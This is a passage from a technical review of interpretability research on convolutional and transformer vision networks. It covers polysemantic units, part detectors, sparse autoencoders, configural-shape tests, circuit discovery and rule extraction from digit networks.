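| Car | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Poodle and pug | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Unit p is polysemantic because it responds to both poodles and cars, but the later units detect each feature correctly when only one is present. When a poodle appears next to a pug, they respond as if a car were present. Superposition therefore works best for features that rarely occur together. It also works better in large layers, because a layer of n units has only n exactly perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n.

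The car unit in this example computes max(0, p + q − 1), the same formula as the earlier detector for a loop with a stem, but poodles and pugs aren't parts of a car. An AND in the weights can decode superposition, so we can't infer composition from it unless we know what the inputs represent.

Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*, test for polysemantic units by examining the previous layer. If a unit responds to two classes because they share a feature, the same units in the previous layer should drive it in both cases. For each class, the researchers list the average contribution of each of these earlier units. They then compare the two lists by cosine similarity, which is 1 for lists in the same proportions. The lists (3, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 3), for example, have a similarity of 0.1. The researchers count a unit as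 polysemantic if the similarity is below 0.5. One filter near the end of ResNet-50 responds to both digital clocks and cauliflowers, and its lists for these two classes have a similarity of 0.47.

The researchers then split such filters. One copy loses the connections that matter mainly for cauliflowers, another loses those for clocks, and a third keeps only the connections specific to neither. Subtracting the third copy restores the original sum:

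(shared + clock) + (shared + cauliflower) − shared = shared + clock + cauliflower

Across all the split filters, each copy responded to new images of its own class at least as strongly as the original filter did (114% and 125% on average), and its activation for the other class was slightly negative. This is good evidence that the two responses come from largely separate connections.

Unfortunately, a useful OR can have separate connections too. Left-facing and right-facing dog heads arrive through different pathways, so a comparison of the two would probably classify their union as polysemantic. Hesse and colleagues avoid this problem because they compare whole classes, and photographs of most breeds include heads facing both ways. For variants within a class, such as plain and crossed 7s, one would also have to look one layer ahead:

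| What the unit does | Earlier units that drive it | Later units that it excites |
|---|---|---|
| Detects one feature shared by two things | Mostly the same for both | Can respond to one or both |
| Merges variants of one thing | Different for each variant | Mostly respond to both variants |
| Responds to unrelated things | Different for each thing | Mostly respond to only one |

The filter that responds to both clocks and cauliflowers should excite the "digital clock" output, even though that output should stay off for cauliflowers. A unit that merges the two kinds of 7 should mainly excite units that respond to both kinds. This test would be practical in a small digit network once someone had sorted the 7s by hand.

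### How many filters match a named part?

The windows and wheels in the car circuit are parts that people have names for. Gonzalez-Garcia, Modolo and Ferrari (2016), in *Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?*, measured how common such detectors are. They used an AlexNet trained to detect objects, and photographs with outlines of 105 parts from 16 kinds of object. They treated every peak in a filter's feature map as a possible detection and counted how many parts the last convolutional layer could find:

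| Criterion | Parts that meet it, out of 105 |
|---|---|
| Filters detect the part fairly reliably (average precision above 30%) | 34 |
| Filters find more than half of its instances, ignoring false alarms | 71 |
| People recognise the part in at least 7 of a filter's 10 strongest images | 59 |

The strictest count is low even though the conditions were generous. The researchers tested the filters on the network's own training images and looked only inside the objects' outlines. They also trained a correction that fitted each detection to the size and shape of the part, which raised the average precision for the best single filter per part from 6.1% to 19.0%. The human count is higher partly because it considers only the strongest activations, where a filter looks most selective.

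The first two rows use sets of filters, and a part counts as found if any filter in the set finds it, so each set acts as an OR. The best sets raised the average precision to 24.2%, and 57% of their filters were not among the best individual filters for the part. Filters in the good sets complemented each other, for instance by finding large and small wheels. This suggests that variants of a part are spread over several filters. But the OR came from a search algorithm, which appears to have chosen and scored the sets on the same images, and that would exaggerate the gain. Showing that AlexNet itself merges these variants would require finding a later unit with positive weights from the same filters.

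Most filters didn't match any part. For an average kind of object, 7% of the 256 filters matched a named part, 3% matched a background such as grass, and 10% matched something else, such as a colour or a group of parts. People found no consistent pattern in 78%.

But the few named parts were disproportionately important. Only about nine filters made a large difference to the score for each kind of object, and 40% of these matched a part. Removing the nine lowered the score from 69.2 to 20.6, while removing all the others lowered it to 40.4. If the score with no filters is close to zero, the two groups together add about 69.2 − 40.4 − 20.6 = 8.2 beyond their separate contributions, so by this measure their effects are mostly additive.

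One filter responded to wheels on cars, legs on cows and paws on cats. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues suggest that the three may share some feature that people don't notice. The filter could also be polysemantic, or respond to the place where an object meets the ground. Comparing the earlier units that drive it in each case would help to decide between these explanations.

### Letters next to a blank

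The best evidence for a conjunctive response comes from networks trained to recognise written words. Agrawal and Dehaene (2024), in *Cracking the neural code for word recognition in convolutional neural networks*, trained a network on photographs and then added 1,000 written words. The French version recognised 88% of test words across different fonts, sizes and positions. To tell FORM from FROM, such a network needs some information about letter order, wherever the word appears.

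For each unit, Agrawal and Dehaene found the letters that activated it most and least. If these were "o" and "x", they tested it with strings such as "oxxx" and "xoxx" at several places in the image. Some units responded to the "o" only at a fixed place in the image, while others responded to it at a fixed place in the word, such as the beginning, even when the whole word moved. In the layer just before the output, 83% of the units responded according to the letter's place in the word.

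Agrawal and Dehaene then put spaces between the letters, as in "x o x". In the early layers, units that had seemed to prefer the first letter of a word also responded to a middle letter if it had a blank on the correct side. These units detect a letter next to a blank, a pair that Agrawal and Dehaene call a "space bigram". One early unit responded to a J at a particular place in the image with a blank to its left, and responded much less to a J without the blank or to a different letter after a blank.

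This is close to a complete test of AND, because it varies the letter and the blank separately. The response is also compositional, since the blank has to be on the correct side and the two kinds of information come from different units. In the previous layer, coarse-pattern filters mark the edges of words, and fine-detail filters encode the shapes of letters. The masking experiments on digits would not have revealed this AND, because they used blank paper as the mask.

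The weights show how later units build on these pairs. Agrawal and Dehaene traced the inputs to a unit that responds most to a G at the start of a word. Units that detect a G in many positions excite it, as do units that detect various round letters after a blank. Units tuned to other letters inhibit it. Each input is imprecise on its own, but together they narrow the response to roughly "G, first position". For units that respond to letters in the middle of a word, letter detectors excite them and space bigrams inhibit them, which amounts to "this letter AND NOT at an edge".

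The evidence for the detailed wiring comes from a handful of example units, so it is unclear how typical that wiring is. Many units respond to several letters, and Agrawal and Dehaene expect that a unit for the letter O might also respond to a ball.

### A digit network with a secret rule

Explanations of InceptionV1 are hard to check because nobody knows the right answer in advance. Casper's *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges* describes a challenge with a known answer. Casper gave every MNIST digit a label of 0 or 1 according to a secret function, trained a small convolutional network on the labels, and invited others to recover the function by studying the network. The network labelled about 96% of the test images correctly.

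The function compares each image, pixel by pixel, with one particular picture of the digit 1 and adds up the differences. It then applies an OR rule, labelling the image 1 if the total distance is below one limit or above another, and 0 if it is in between.

Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn solved the challenge by studying the 200 units before the output. When they plotted the activations for all the images in two dimensions, the points formed a V, with the images labelled 0 at its corner. Prototypes for the units along one arm resembled the picture of the 1, and prototypes for the units along the other arm resembled its negative. They identified 48 units as detectors of the 1, 31 as detectors of the negative and 121 as useless. The network outputs 1 if either group of detectors is active enough, and 0 otherwise.

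They summarised this with a score. If x is a pixel of the image and t is the same pixel of the template (0 for blank, 1 for ink), the score is the sum of x × (t − ½) over all pixels. This looks different from Casper's distance, but the two are nearly equivalent. The difference at a pixel is x where the template is blank and 1 − x where it has ink, so for a template without grey pixels

distance = (number of inked pixels in the template) − 2 × score.

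The score is high for images close to the template and low for images close to the negative. With suitable limits, it predicted 96.2% of the network's answers.

Heimersheim and Hobbhahn then switched off one group of detectors at a time, setting each unit to its lowest activation on any image. The effect on accuracy was as follows:

| Units switched off | Images more like the 1 | Images more like the negative |
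|---|---|---|
| Detectors of the 1 | Falls to chance | Hardly changes |
| Detectors of the negative | Hardly changes | Falls to chance |

This is the pattern that an OR predicts, and the kind of test that was missing for ExplaiNN's Great Danes.

In a stricter test, called causal scrubbing, the solvers replaced each unit's activation with its activation on another image that should be interchangeable if their explanation was right. They could use any image for a useless unit, but needed one with a similar score for an active detector. When they replaced all the units' activations this way, 93% to 94% of the network's answers stayed the same, so the explanation accounts for most of what the network does.

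The solution resembles a rule in its final decision, but its two conditions are templates. The units compare the whole image with a picture of a 1 or its negative, and the explanation involves no loops or strokes. This is good evidence that a convolutional network can learn an OR when its labels require one, but it is no evidence of composition. An ordinary digit network is trained on different labels and may not contain anything similar.

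Casper called the result a clear win for this kind of analysis but regretted having published the template as a hint, because one person used it to find the function without looking inside the network. A second challenge used a transformer (the type of network behind language models) and a more complicated function. The same two solvers concluded that the network had mostly interpolated between nearby examples and that they couldn't practically recover the function from it. Casper takes this as a reason to doubt that networks generally learn something like a program.

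### From units to directions

If a network spreads its features over several units, a search of single units will miss many parts and alternatives. Much of the work on vision networks in 2025 and 2026 therefore studies directions, which are patterns of activation across a whole layer. In the example with the poodle and the pug, "p and q equally active" is the direction for cars. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes how the limits of single units led researchers to study directions instead.

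The main tool for finding directions is the sparse autoencoder. This is a separate small network that learns a long list of directions and rewrites each set of activations as a sum of a few of them:

activations ≈ constant + f₁ × direction 1 + f₂ × direction 2 + …

A penalty on the strengths f₁, f₂ and so on keeps most of them at zero.

Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, applied sparse autoencoders to the network that Olah and colleagues had studied. The known curve detectors did not cover curves at certain angles. Some of the directions the autoencoders found filled these gaps, so the network did represent those curves, but not in single units. Gorton also examined a unit that responds to curves in two very different orientations. The autoencoder split it into a left curve, a right curve and a leftover "double curve". A higher sparsity penalty weakened the double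 curve and strengthened the other two.

Gorton suspected that the double curve was a failure of the autoencoder, which would make the original unit polysemantic. That is plausible, but the autoencoder's penalty also encourages such splits. If two alternatives seldom occur together and each has its own activation pattern, using one direction for each incurs a smaller penalty than using a shared direction plus corrections. An autoencoder might split left-facing and right-facing dog heads for the same reason, even in a layer where later units respond to them in the same way.

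The penalty can have the opposite effect on parts. Suppose p detects loops and q detects strokes, and both are 1 for a 9. Describing the 9 as "loop plus stroke" gives a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2, while a single direction halfway between them gives only √2, about 1.41. If loops and strokes usually appear together, the autoencoder may therefore learn one direction for "9" that obscures the two parts. As with the AND and OR effects found by masking, the logic that appears in the result depends partly on the penalty.

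Gorton presented selected examples and did not measure how typical they were. Bozoukov (2025) extended the work to later layers in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*. Researchers are now studying how far the directions can be trusted. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) cites advice that naming a direction should involve controlled interventions as well as a look at the strongest examples. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) examines how interpretable such directions are in vision networks and cites a study of whether sparse autoencoders do better than random baselines.

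Other researchers are reconstructing circuits from directions. Kim, Han and Kwak (2026), in *From Local to Global to Mechanistic*, start from the activations of all filters at one image position. They look for recurring directions in them, identify the pixels responsible for each, and draw a graph of how strongly directions in one layer contribute to directions in the next. Such a graph could show that the wheel and window directions both contribute to the car direction. Testing whether both are necessary would still require removing each contribution separately.

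Researchers also still study single units. *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (2025) ranks units by how polysemantic they seem, so that researchers can choose which ones to trace in detail. In *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chouman, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) studied a network that classifies small photographs and selected the eight filters, out of 224, most closely associated with each class. Multiplying the activations of a class's eight filters by 30 to 70 switched the network's answer to that class in 76% of trials, compared with 7% for random filters.

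No real photograph is likely to produce activations that large, so the paper's other experiment is more informative. It set the eight filters to zero and tested the network on images it had previously classified correctly. Accuracy fell to 62%, while removing eight random filters lowered it by only about 4 percentage points. The selected filters clearly matter, but the network doesn't need all eight together, because it still recognised most of the images without any of them.

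## Tests of whether whole networks use parts and their arrangement

A network with good part detectors may still classify images without using the arrangement of the parts. The car circuit contains a unit that responds most strongly to windows above wheels, but many other units also influence the network's output. Researchers can test whether the output depends on arrangement by rearranging an image and checking whether the output changes.

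Here are a 9 and two rearrangements of it:

```
. # # # #     . # # # #     . . . . #
. # . . #     . # . . #     . . . . #
. # # # #     . # # # #     . . . . #
. . . . #     . # . . .     . # # # #
. . . . #     . # . . .     . # . . #
. . . . #     . # . . .     . # # # #
```

Flipping the bottom half of a 9 and sliding it back under the loop gives a P. Swapping the two halves gives a d. A network that only detects a loop and a stroke would classify the 9, the P and the d all as 9s. A unit that responds to loops in the upper half and strokes in the lower half would reject the d but still accept the P. So how much we can learn from a test depends on how thoroughly it changes the arrangement.

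### Animals put back together wrongly

In 2022, Nicholas Baker and James Elder tested people and convolutional networks on silhouettes of animals. They cut each silhouette in half horizontally, flipped the bottom half and rejoined the pieces. The study's data (Baker, 2022, in *Deep Learning Models Fail to Capture the Holistic Nature*) label these figures "Frankenstein" and also include whole and "fragmented" silhouettes.

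People were worse at recognising the Frankensteins than the whole animals, while the networks did about as well on both. Changes intended to make the networks more like the brain didn't make them sensitive to the rearrangement. York University, where Elder works, said in a statement that these networks lack the "configural shape perception" that people use, and that this could be dangerous in real applications.

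The result is good evidence that the networks didn't rely on the exact alignment of the two halves. But the flip leaves the top half above the bottom half, so a network could use a coarse rule such as "head above legs" and still accept a Frankenstein. Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) point out in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* that the flip doesn't change shapes that are symmetric from left to right, such as an 8.

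In an earlier study, *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018) scrambled the parts more thoroughly. Human accuracy fell to 28%, but the networks gave the scrambled silhouettes the same labels as the intact ones. When the researchers kept the overall shape but made its edges jagged, people had no difficulty and the networks failed.

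*Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks* (2023) reports that the networks had originally classified the silhouettes in these two experiments correctly. This rules out the explanation that the networks couldn't classify silhouettes. However, choosing silhouettes this way may have favoured animals with the most distinctive local outlines, which are the most likely to remain recognisable after scrambling.

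### Training that rewards arrangement

The networks in these studies had learned from photographs, which can often be classified by texture and local detail alone. Jang, Sinha and Boix (2024), in *Configural processing as an optimized strategy for robust object recognition*, instead trained networks on patterns made of several handwritten letters. In the "configural" task, all 24 classes used the same letters and differed only in their arrangement, while in the "local" task, the classes differed in their letters.

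To test a network, the researchers gave it a rotated or shrunken pattern and four candidates, and it had to pick the candidate from the same class. None of these classes had appeared in training. Networks trained on only four classes did rather poorly on the configural task, but accuracy rose quickly when the same number of training images covered more classes.

The researchers then built patterns from letters that were absent from training. Accuracy on the local task fell markedly, but accuracy on the configural task didn't change. In another experiment, the training patterns differed in both letters and arrangement, so the networks could use either clue. The networks later did much better when only arrangement was informative than when only the letters were. Jang and colleagues argue that the networks relied more on arrangement because it is a more reliable clue when patterns rotate or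 change size.

They also looked at single units in ResNet-50, checking whether the 20 patterns that activated each unit most had letters or arrangements in common. Early units tended to be selective for letters and later ones for arrangements. Adding recurrent connections, which let a network process its own activations repeatedly, made no noticeable difference.

Convolutional networks can learn to use arrangement when it helps with the task, but they may not be composing parts, as in building a 9 from a loop and a stem. If accuracy doesn't depend on which letters appear, the network may be responding to a layout of inky blobs without detecting the letters as parts. A stricter task would use classes that contain the same letters in different orders, like FORM and FROM.

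Arrangement also helps distinguish faces, because nearly all of them have the same parts. *Deep convolutional neural networks are sensitive to face configuration* (2024) describes experiments that altered either the features of a face, for example by exchanging the eyes, or their placement, and measured how much the network's representation changed. The paper compares placement in a face to the positions of windows in a house, which help little in recognising it as a house. A network trained on object categories may therefore ignore placement.

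### Two objects from the same pieces

Doshi and colleagues created a harder test with an image generator. Each pair of images shows two different objects, such as a wolf and an elephant, made from the same 16 square pieces in a different order. At every step, the generator computed one change to make the picture more like a wolf and another to make the rearranged picture more like an elephant, then combined the two.

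A network solves a pair only if it recognises both objects. A network that ignored arrangement completely would give both pictures the same answer and never solve a pair. Random guessing among the nine categories would solve 1 in 81 pairs.

Doshi and colleagues tested 86 trained networks. Many were vision transformers, which divide an image into small patches. In each layer of a transformer, a step called attention lets every patch take in information from other patches, including distant ones. These are some of the scores:

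| Network | Type | Training | Pairs solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | Transformer | Images with captions | 77.8% |
| DINOv2-B/14 | Transformer | Images without labels | 61.1% |
| ViT-B/16 | Transformer | Images with category labels | 23.6% |
| ResNet-50 | Convolutional | Images with category labels | 16.7% |
| BagNet-33 | Convolutional, limited to 33-pixel windows | Images with category labels | 5.5% |

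The best networks came close to human scores. Accuracy on ordinary photographs poorly predicted these scores. SigLIP and the ViT-B/16 trained on labels both classify about 75% of ImageNet photographs correctly, but SigLIP solved more than three times as many pairs.

All these scores are multiples of 1/72, within rounding, which suggests that the test had 72 pairs. If so, ResNet-50 solved 12 and the labelled ViT-B/16 solved 17, a difference too small to rank them. The gap between these two and the leading transformers is much too large to be due to chance.

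Rearranging the pieces creates new edges where they meet, and a network might recognise the objects from these edges alone. BagNet-33 is a control for this shortcut. Its windows are large enough to cover a seam, but it solved hardly any pairs. This makes very local shortcuts unlikely, although a network could still use a larger feature, such as a trunk that crosses two pieces.

The researchers also tested training methods that make networks favour shape over texture when the two conflict, as in a picture of a cat with elephant skin. These methods increased that preference considerably but barely improved the anagram scores. A network can therefore rely more on outlines than on textures and still make little use of how the outlines fit together.

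*When Models See Wholes* (Doshi, Fel and colleagues, 2026) reports that transformers trained on captions or unlabelled images are strongly sensitive to arrangement, while convolutional networks and transformers trained on labels are not. Attention alone is evidently not enough to produce this sensitivity. It may not be necessary either, but the caption-trained networks listed in the 2025 study are all transformers. Testing a convolutional network trained on captions would help separate the effects of architecture and training.

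### How the successful networks do it

In the 2025 study, Doshi and colleagues restricted attention in DINOv2 one layer at a time. The anagram score dropped sharply when each patch could use only patches up to one or two steps away, especially when the restriction was in a middle layer. The score hardly changed when each patch could use only more distant patches. The ViT-B/16 trained with labels depended less on distant patches.

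The two restrictions compared in DINOv2 remove very different numbers of patches. Its grid has 256 patches, and at most 13 of them are within two steps of any given patch. Keeping only these nearby patches therefore removes about 95% of the available patches, while excluding them removes only about 5%. A fairer control would leave each patch with 13 distant patches chosen at random. The experiment shows that the middle layers need more than their immediate neighbourhood, but not that distance itself matters.

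Doshi and colleagues used a second analysis that also works for convolutional networks. They compared activations for three kinds of image pair: the same pieces forming different objects, different pieces forming the same kind of object, and different pieces forming different objects. In the early layers of EVA-CLIP, another caption-trained transformer, pictures with the same pieces had the most similar activations. Just past the middle of the network, pictures of the same kind of object began to show similar activations, and by the final layers sharing pieces made no difference. In ResNet-50, pictures with the same pieces remained the most similar throughout.

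*Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* (2026) examines how DINOv2 keeps track of position. The method splits every activation into three parts:

activation = overall average + effect of position + content

Suppose one number in the network's description of a patch averages 2 over all images and positions, but 3 over all images at the top left. If it is 7 at the top left of one photograph, it splits into the overall average of 2, plus 1 due to position and 4 due to what this photograph shows there.

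The study tested whether a linear predictor could recover a patch's position from its activations. The predictor was almost perfect in the early layers of both DINOv2 and a label-trained ViT-B/16. DINOv2 kept this information through more of its middle layers, whereas the two-dimensional layout in ViT-B/16 had collapsed to nearly a line by then. Accuracy fell to about 20% towards the end of both networks.

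The same method measures what makes one patch attend to another. Content matters most in both networks, but DINOv2 makes more use of combinations of content and position. A car detector would need something like this, since it has to register that a patch both shows a wheel and is below the windows.

The explanation is plausible, but the comparison involves only two networks, which differ in more than how well they preserve position. One could test the explanation by deleting the position part from DINOv2's middle layers and rerunning the anagrams.

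### Cutting objects at their joints

The edges of the anagrams' square pieces can cut through a leg or an ear anywhere, and Doshi and colleagues acknowledge that their test doesn't directly probe composition from parts. Jacob, Pramod and colleagues (2021), in *Qualitative similarities and differences in visual object representations*, compared cuts at natural and unnatural places. People searching among intact copies of an object take longer to find one broken at a natural joint than one broken elsewhere. For a 9, a natural cut would separate the loop from the stem, and an unnatural one might go through the loop.

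Jacob and colleagues looked for a similar effect in a VGG-16 trained on photographs. They measured how much each cut changed the activations in a layer:

index = (change from unnatural cut − change from natural cut) ÷ (sum of the two changes)

If the unnatural cut changes the activations by 3 and the natural one by 2, the index is 0.2. A positive value matches human perception. In VGG-16, the index was positive in the middle layers but negative from the fourth or fifth group of convolutional layers onwards. An untrained VGG-16 showed no such decline, so training caused the reversal.

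A second experiment used objects without gaps. The researchers used the differences between two objects' parts to predict how different the whole objects were. Natural parts gave better predictions only over a short stretch of the later layers, and the trend was similar in the untrained network. Jacob and colleagues conclude that VGG-16 doesn't systematically divide objects into parts, and they reached the same conclusion for AlexNet, GoogLeNet and two versions of ResNet.

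The negative index does not rule out composition, though. A loop detector should tolerate a gap below the loop, but a unit that requires a loop joined to a stem may stop responding. If the later layers contain many such units, a natural cut could change those layers' activations a great deal. The index compares whole layers, so it can't distinguish this from a lack of part detectors. Recording single units' responses to the loop, the stem, and the two together, with and without a gap, would be more informative.

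Jacob and colleagues also tested networks on large shapes made up of small ones. The untrained VGG-16 was more sensitive to changes in the large shape, but all five trained networks were more sensitive to changes in the small ones. They speculate that training on ImageNet, which has roughly 90 categories of dog, favours sensitivity to fine detail. This fits the results with scrambled silhouettes.

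### Following pixels through a digit network

For the MNIST part of *Understanding the Role of Pathways in a Deep Neural Network*, Lyu, Pang and Wang (2024) fine-tuned an ImageNet-trained VGG-16 on the digits, reaching 98% accuracy. They then traced how each pixel spreads through the filters to later feature maps. ReLU and pooling block the paths that were inactive for the image, and a further step keeps only the feature maps most important for classification. Pixels whose strongest pathways lead to the same feature map count as one part.

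Early layers generally divided an image into more parts than later ones. An early layer divided a photograph of a car from another dataset into at least five parts, including the car's body and the background, but the last pooling layer divided it into only three. Lyu and colleagues also tested images containing up to three separate digits and concluded that the network "learns the image as a whole" and doesn't first separate the digits.

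This conclusion is doubtful because the tracing method adds 1 to every weight. A weight of −0.1 becomes 0.9 and a weight of 0.1 becomes 1.1, so a connection that suppresses a unit counts almost as much as one that excites it. Repeated pooling also shrinks a small image to a single position in the last layer, so some merging is inevitable whatever the network has learned. Tracing an untrained network would show how much merging occurs without learning.

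The network also did poorly on the task with several digits, where about 44% of the digits it reported were wrong and it missed 42% of those present. It may have failed to separate the digits because it hadn't learned the task well. Unlike masking half a digit, tracing pathways doesn't test whether the answer depends on a particular part.

### A separate subnetwork for each condition

A network might combine two conditions by computing each separately, or it might learn a single template that covers both. In *Break It Down*, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) devised a way to tell these apart, and they call the first case "structural compositionality". In one of their tasks, the network receives four images, each containing two shapes. In three of the images, one shape is inside the other and touches it. The network has to pick out the fourth, which breaks at least one of these conditions.

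After training a network on this task, the researchers freeze its weights and give each weight a switch. They train the switches on a new task in which only "inside" matters, with a penalty that keeps as few weights on as possible. The weights left on form a candidate subnetwork for "inside". The researchers test this subnetwork alone, then test the original network with only the subnetwork removed.

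If the original network computes the two conditions separately, the results should look like this:

| What remains | Odd image: touching but not inside | Odd image: inside but not touching |
|---|---|---|
| Only the "inside" subnetwork | Finds it | Fails |
| Everything except that subnetwork | Fails | Finds it |

With a single template, the two columns should be about equal in each row. The second row is the more convincing test, because choosing which weights to keep is itself a kind of training and may produce a working "inside" detector that the original network didn't use.

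Lepori and colleagues tested three rules, each combining two of the conditions "inside", "touching" and a condition on number. ResNet-50 and a wider version of it learned the tasks almost perfectly. A vision transformer never exceeded 90% on any of them, so the researchers left it out of the analysis.

All the trained ResNet-50 networks seemed to compute the two conditions of one rule separately. For the rule that combined number and touching, "touching" had its own small subnetwork, but the computation of number was spread more widely. The researchers also ran the procedure on randomly initialised networks as a control. Three of the six ResNet-50 results did not differ significantly from this control: the result for number in the number-and-touching rule, and both results for the remaining rule.

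The evidence for convolutional networks is therefore weaker than the paper's general conclusion that models "often exhibit structural compositionality". Still, the positive cases show that ordinary training can produce an AND in which removing one condition leaves the other largely intact.

Pretraining made the subnetworks of BERT-Small, a small language model, more distinct in tasks about grammatical agreement, but it gave no apparent benefit in the image tasks. The comparison is uneven because BERT-Small's pretraining used a large body of general text, while ResNet-50's used the researchers' own images of shapes.

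The method can find only conditions that someone has thought of in advance. It also reveals little about how a subnetwork detects "inside", which is a relation between two shapes. The labels in these tasks force the network to use both conditions, while a network can classify digits without separate detectors for loops and stems. One could apply the method to digits by training the switches to isolate a subnetwork that detects a loop in the upper half, then checking whether removing it makes the network misclassify 9s but not 7s. Lepori and colleagues do not settle whether networks with separable conditions handle new combinations better.

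### Circuits that researchers can join

Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through Circuits*, looked for a separate circuit for each class of object in vision transformers. They treated the network as a graph whose edges carry information between components. They used software to make a copy of each photograph with the object removed and the background filled in. They replaced the information on one edge at a time with the corresponding information from the copy. If the score for the correct class hardly changed, they left that edge out of the circuit.

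In a transformer trained on ImageNet, fewer than 10% of the edges were enough to recognise a class almost perfectly. In a second transformer, OpenCLIP, the researchers joined the circuits for pairs of classes, and the combined circuits could distinguish the two classes without further training. They describe this as compositional structure.

Joining the circuits for churches and parachutes produces a network that can recognise either class. This is closer to an OR over classes than to building a 9 out of a loop and a stem. It shows that the circuits can work in the same network, but not whether the church circuit combines a tower with a roof, or whether their arrangement matters. Lepori and colleagues' test comes closer to an AND, because both conditions contribute to the same answer.

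The circuits also varied from one sample to the next. Żukowska and colleagues extracted 20 circuits for each class, each from a different set of 128 photographs. The overlap between two circuits for the same class was typically 0.6 to 0.8, measured by intersection over union as in network dissection, but with edges instead of pixels. If each circuit had 100 edges, an overlap of 0.6 would mean they shared 75.

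The researchers interpret this as redundancy, meaning that any of several partly different circuits can do the same job, like an OR. They may be right, but imprecise measurement would also produce different circuits. The overlap increased steadily as they used more photographs, from 8 up to 128, so at least some of the variation comes from small samples. The search order may add to it, since removing one edge can change how important the next one seems.

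The cutting test suggested for the Great Danes would help here. One could take two circuits for the same class and cut the edges found only in the first, then those found only in the second, and then both sets. If the full network still recognized the class with both sets cut, either the shared edges are enough or the network has other ways to recognize it.

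## Replacing a convolutional network with extracted rules

If a network works by rules, researchers should be able to write those rules down, run them instead of the network and get the same answers. They have tried to do this since the 1990s, in two main ways.

One way to replace a network with rules is to treat it as a black box, recording its outputs for thousands of digit images and fitting rules to the pairs of images and outputs. The other is to find a rule for each unit in terms of the units in the previous layer. ExplaiNN's rules also come from inside the network, but they describe which units are on together and can't replace it.

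Black-box rules are easier to find, but they can match the network's answers without resembling how it reaches them. For example, the two designs for recognising plain and crossed 7s give the same answers, so black-box rules can't distinguish them, though rules for the internal units could.

### Fidelity, accuracy and size

Fidelity is the share of inputs on which the rules give the same answer as the network. Accuracy is the share on which they give the correct answer. Suppose a network misreads 5 of 100 digits:

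| Rule set | Fidelity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats every answer, including the five mistakes | 100% | 95% |
| Reads every digit correctly | 95% | 100% |

The first rule set describes the network better, although the second is the better classifier. High fidelity is weaker evidence that the rules describe the network well when both the rules and the network are very accurate, because they agree on most images just by being right. Two classifiers that are each 99% accurate must agree on at least 98% of images, however differently they work.

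The usual measure of a rule set's size is the total number of conditions in all its rules. The rule "If there is a loop in the upper half and a stem in the lower half, it is a 9" adds two conditions.

*Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (2025) also requires a rule set to be consistent, meaning that some network could satisfy all its rules at once, and exhaustive, meaning that the rules allow at most one answer for each input. The rule for the 9 is consistent, but on its own it is not exhaustive, because it does not determine the answer for any image without a loop above a stem.

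### A search for M-of-N rules

Odense and d'Avila Garcez (2020), in *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks*, search for a rule of the form "at least M of these N conditions" for each unit:

1. Choose a cut-off for the unit's activation, taking the value that is most informative about the network's answer.
2. Choose a cut-off for each of the unit's inputs, taking the value that is most informative about whether the unit is on.
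3. Turn every input with a negative weight into a "not" condition.
4. Sort the conditions by the size of their weights.
5. For every N, take the first N conditions and score the rule for every M.

A unit with 25 inputs has 325 such rules, plus "always on" and "never on". Without the sorting, the search would have to consider more than 33 million sets of inputs. Sorting can miss the best rule when inputs are correlated, as neighbouring pixels usually are. For a convolutional filter, the search uses only the image position that is most informative about the answer.

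The score balances two things:

loss = error + β × complexity

The error is the share of test images on which the rule and the unit disagree. The complexity depends on how long the rule is when written as an OR of ANDs. A 2-of-3 rule becomes (a AND b) OR (a AND c) OR (b AND c), which has 6 conditions, and an M-of-N rule has M × C(N, M). Odense and d'Avila Garcez divide the logarithm of this number by the logarithm of the largest possible value, so complexity ranges from 0 to 1.

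They illustrate the trade-off with a unit that covers a patch of 5 by 5 pixels, in a network that classifies pictures of clothing. The complexities and losses below follow from their formulas:

| Rule | Conditions as an OR of ANDs | Complexity | Error | Loss, β = 0 | Loss, β = 0.1 | Loss, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5-of-13 | 6,435 | 0.49 | 0.025 | **0.025** | 0.074 | 0.511 |
| 3-of-4 | 12 | 0.14 | 0.043 | 0.043 | **0.057** | 0.181 |
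| 1-of-1 | 1 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.130 | 0.130 | **0.130** |

(The paper prints these errors with a percent sign, but they are almost certainly fractions. It also prints an error of "0.013%" for a layer whose accuracy its results table gives as 98.7%.)

The best rule for a unit therefore depends on how much complexity the researcher will accept. The measure also overstates the complexity of M-of-N rules, since it counts "5 of these 13 pixels" as 6,435 conditions, even though the short form is much easier to understand.

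### Three digit networks

Odense and d'Avila Garcez then compared three networks trained on MNIST. Each had two convolutional layers, a layer of 128 units and an output layer. The first network used ReLU in its convolutional layers, and the second used tanh, a function that levels off at −1 and 1. The third was an autoencoder whose first three layers learned to reconstruct images without using labels. Only its output layer learned to classify digits.

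| Layer | ReLU | Tanh | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 (convolutional) | The best rules are long | Much shorter rules do nearly as well | In layer 2, more accurate than ReLU at every length |
| 3 (128 units) | Much harder than layers 1 and 2 | Also much harder, but shorter rules lose less accuracy than with ReLU | Easier than in the other two networks |
| 4 (output) | Short, accurate rules | Short, accurate rules | No accurate rules of any length |

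The advantage of tanh makes sense because the function levels off, so many activations end up near one of two values, roughly as on/off rules assume. Odense and d'Avila Garcez suggest that this leaves fewer inputs that matter only slightly.

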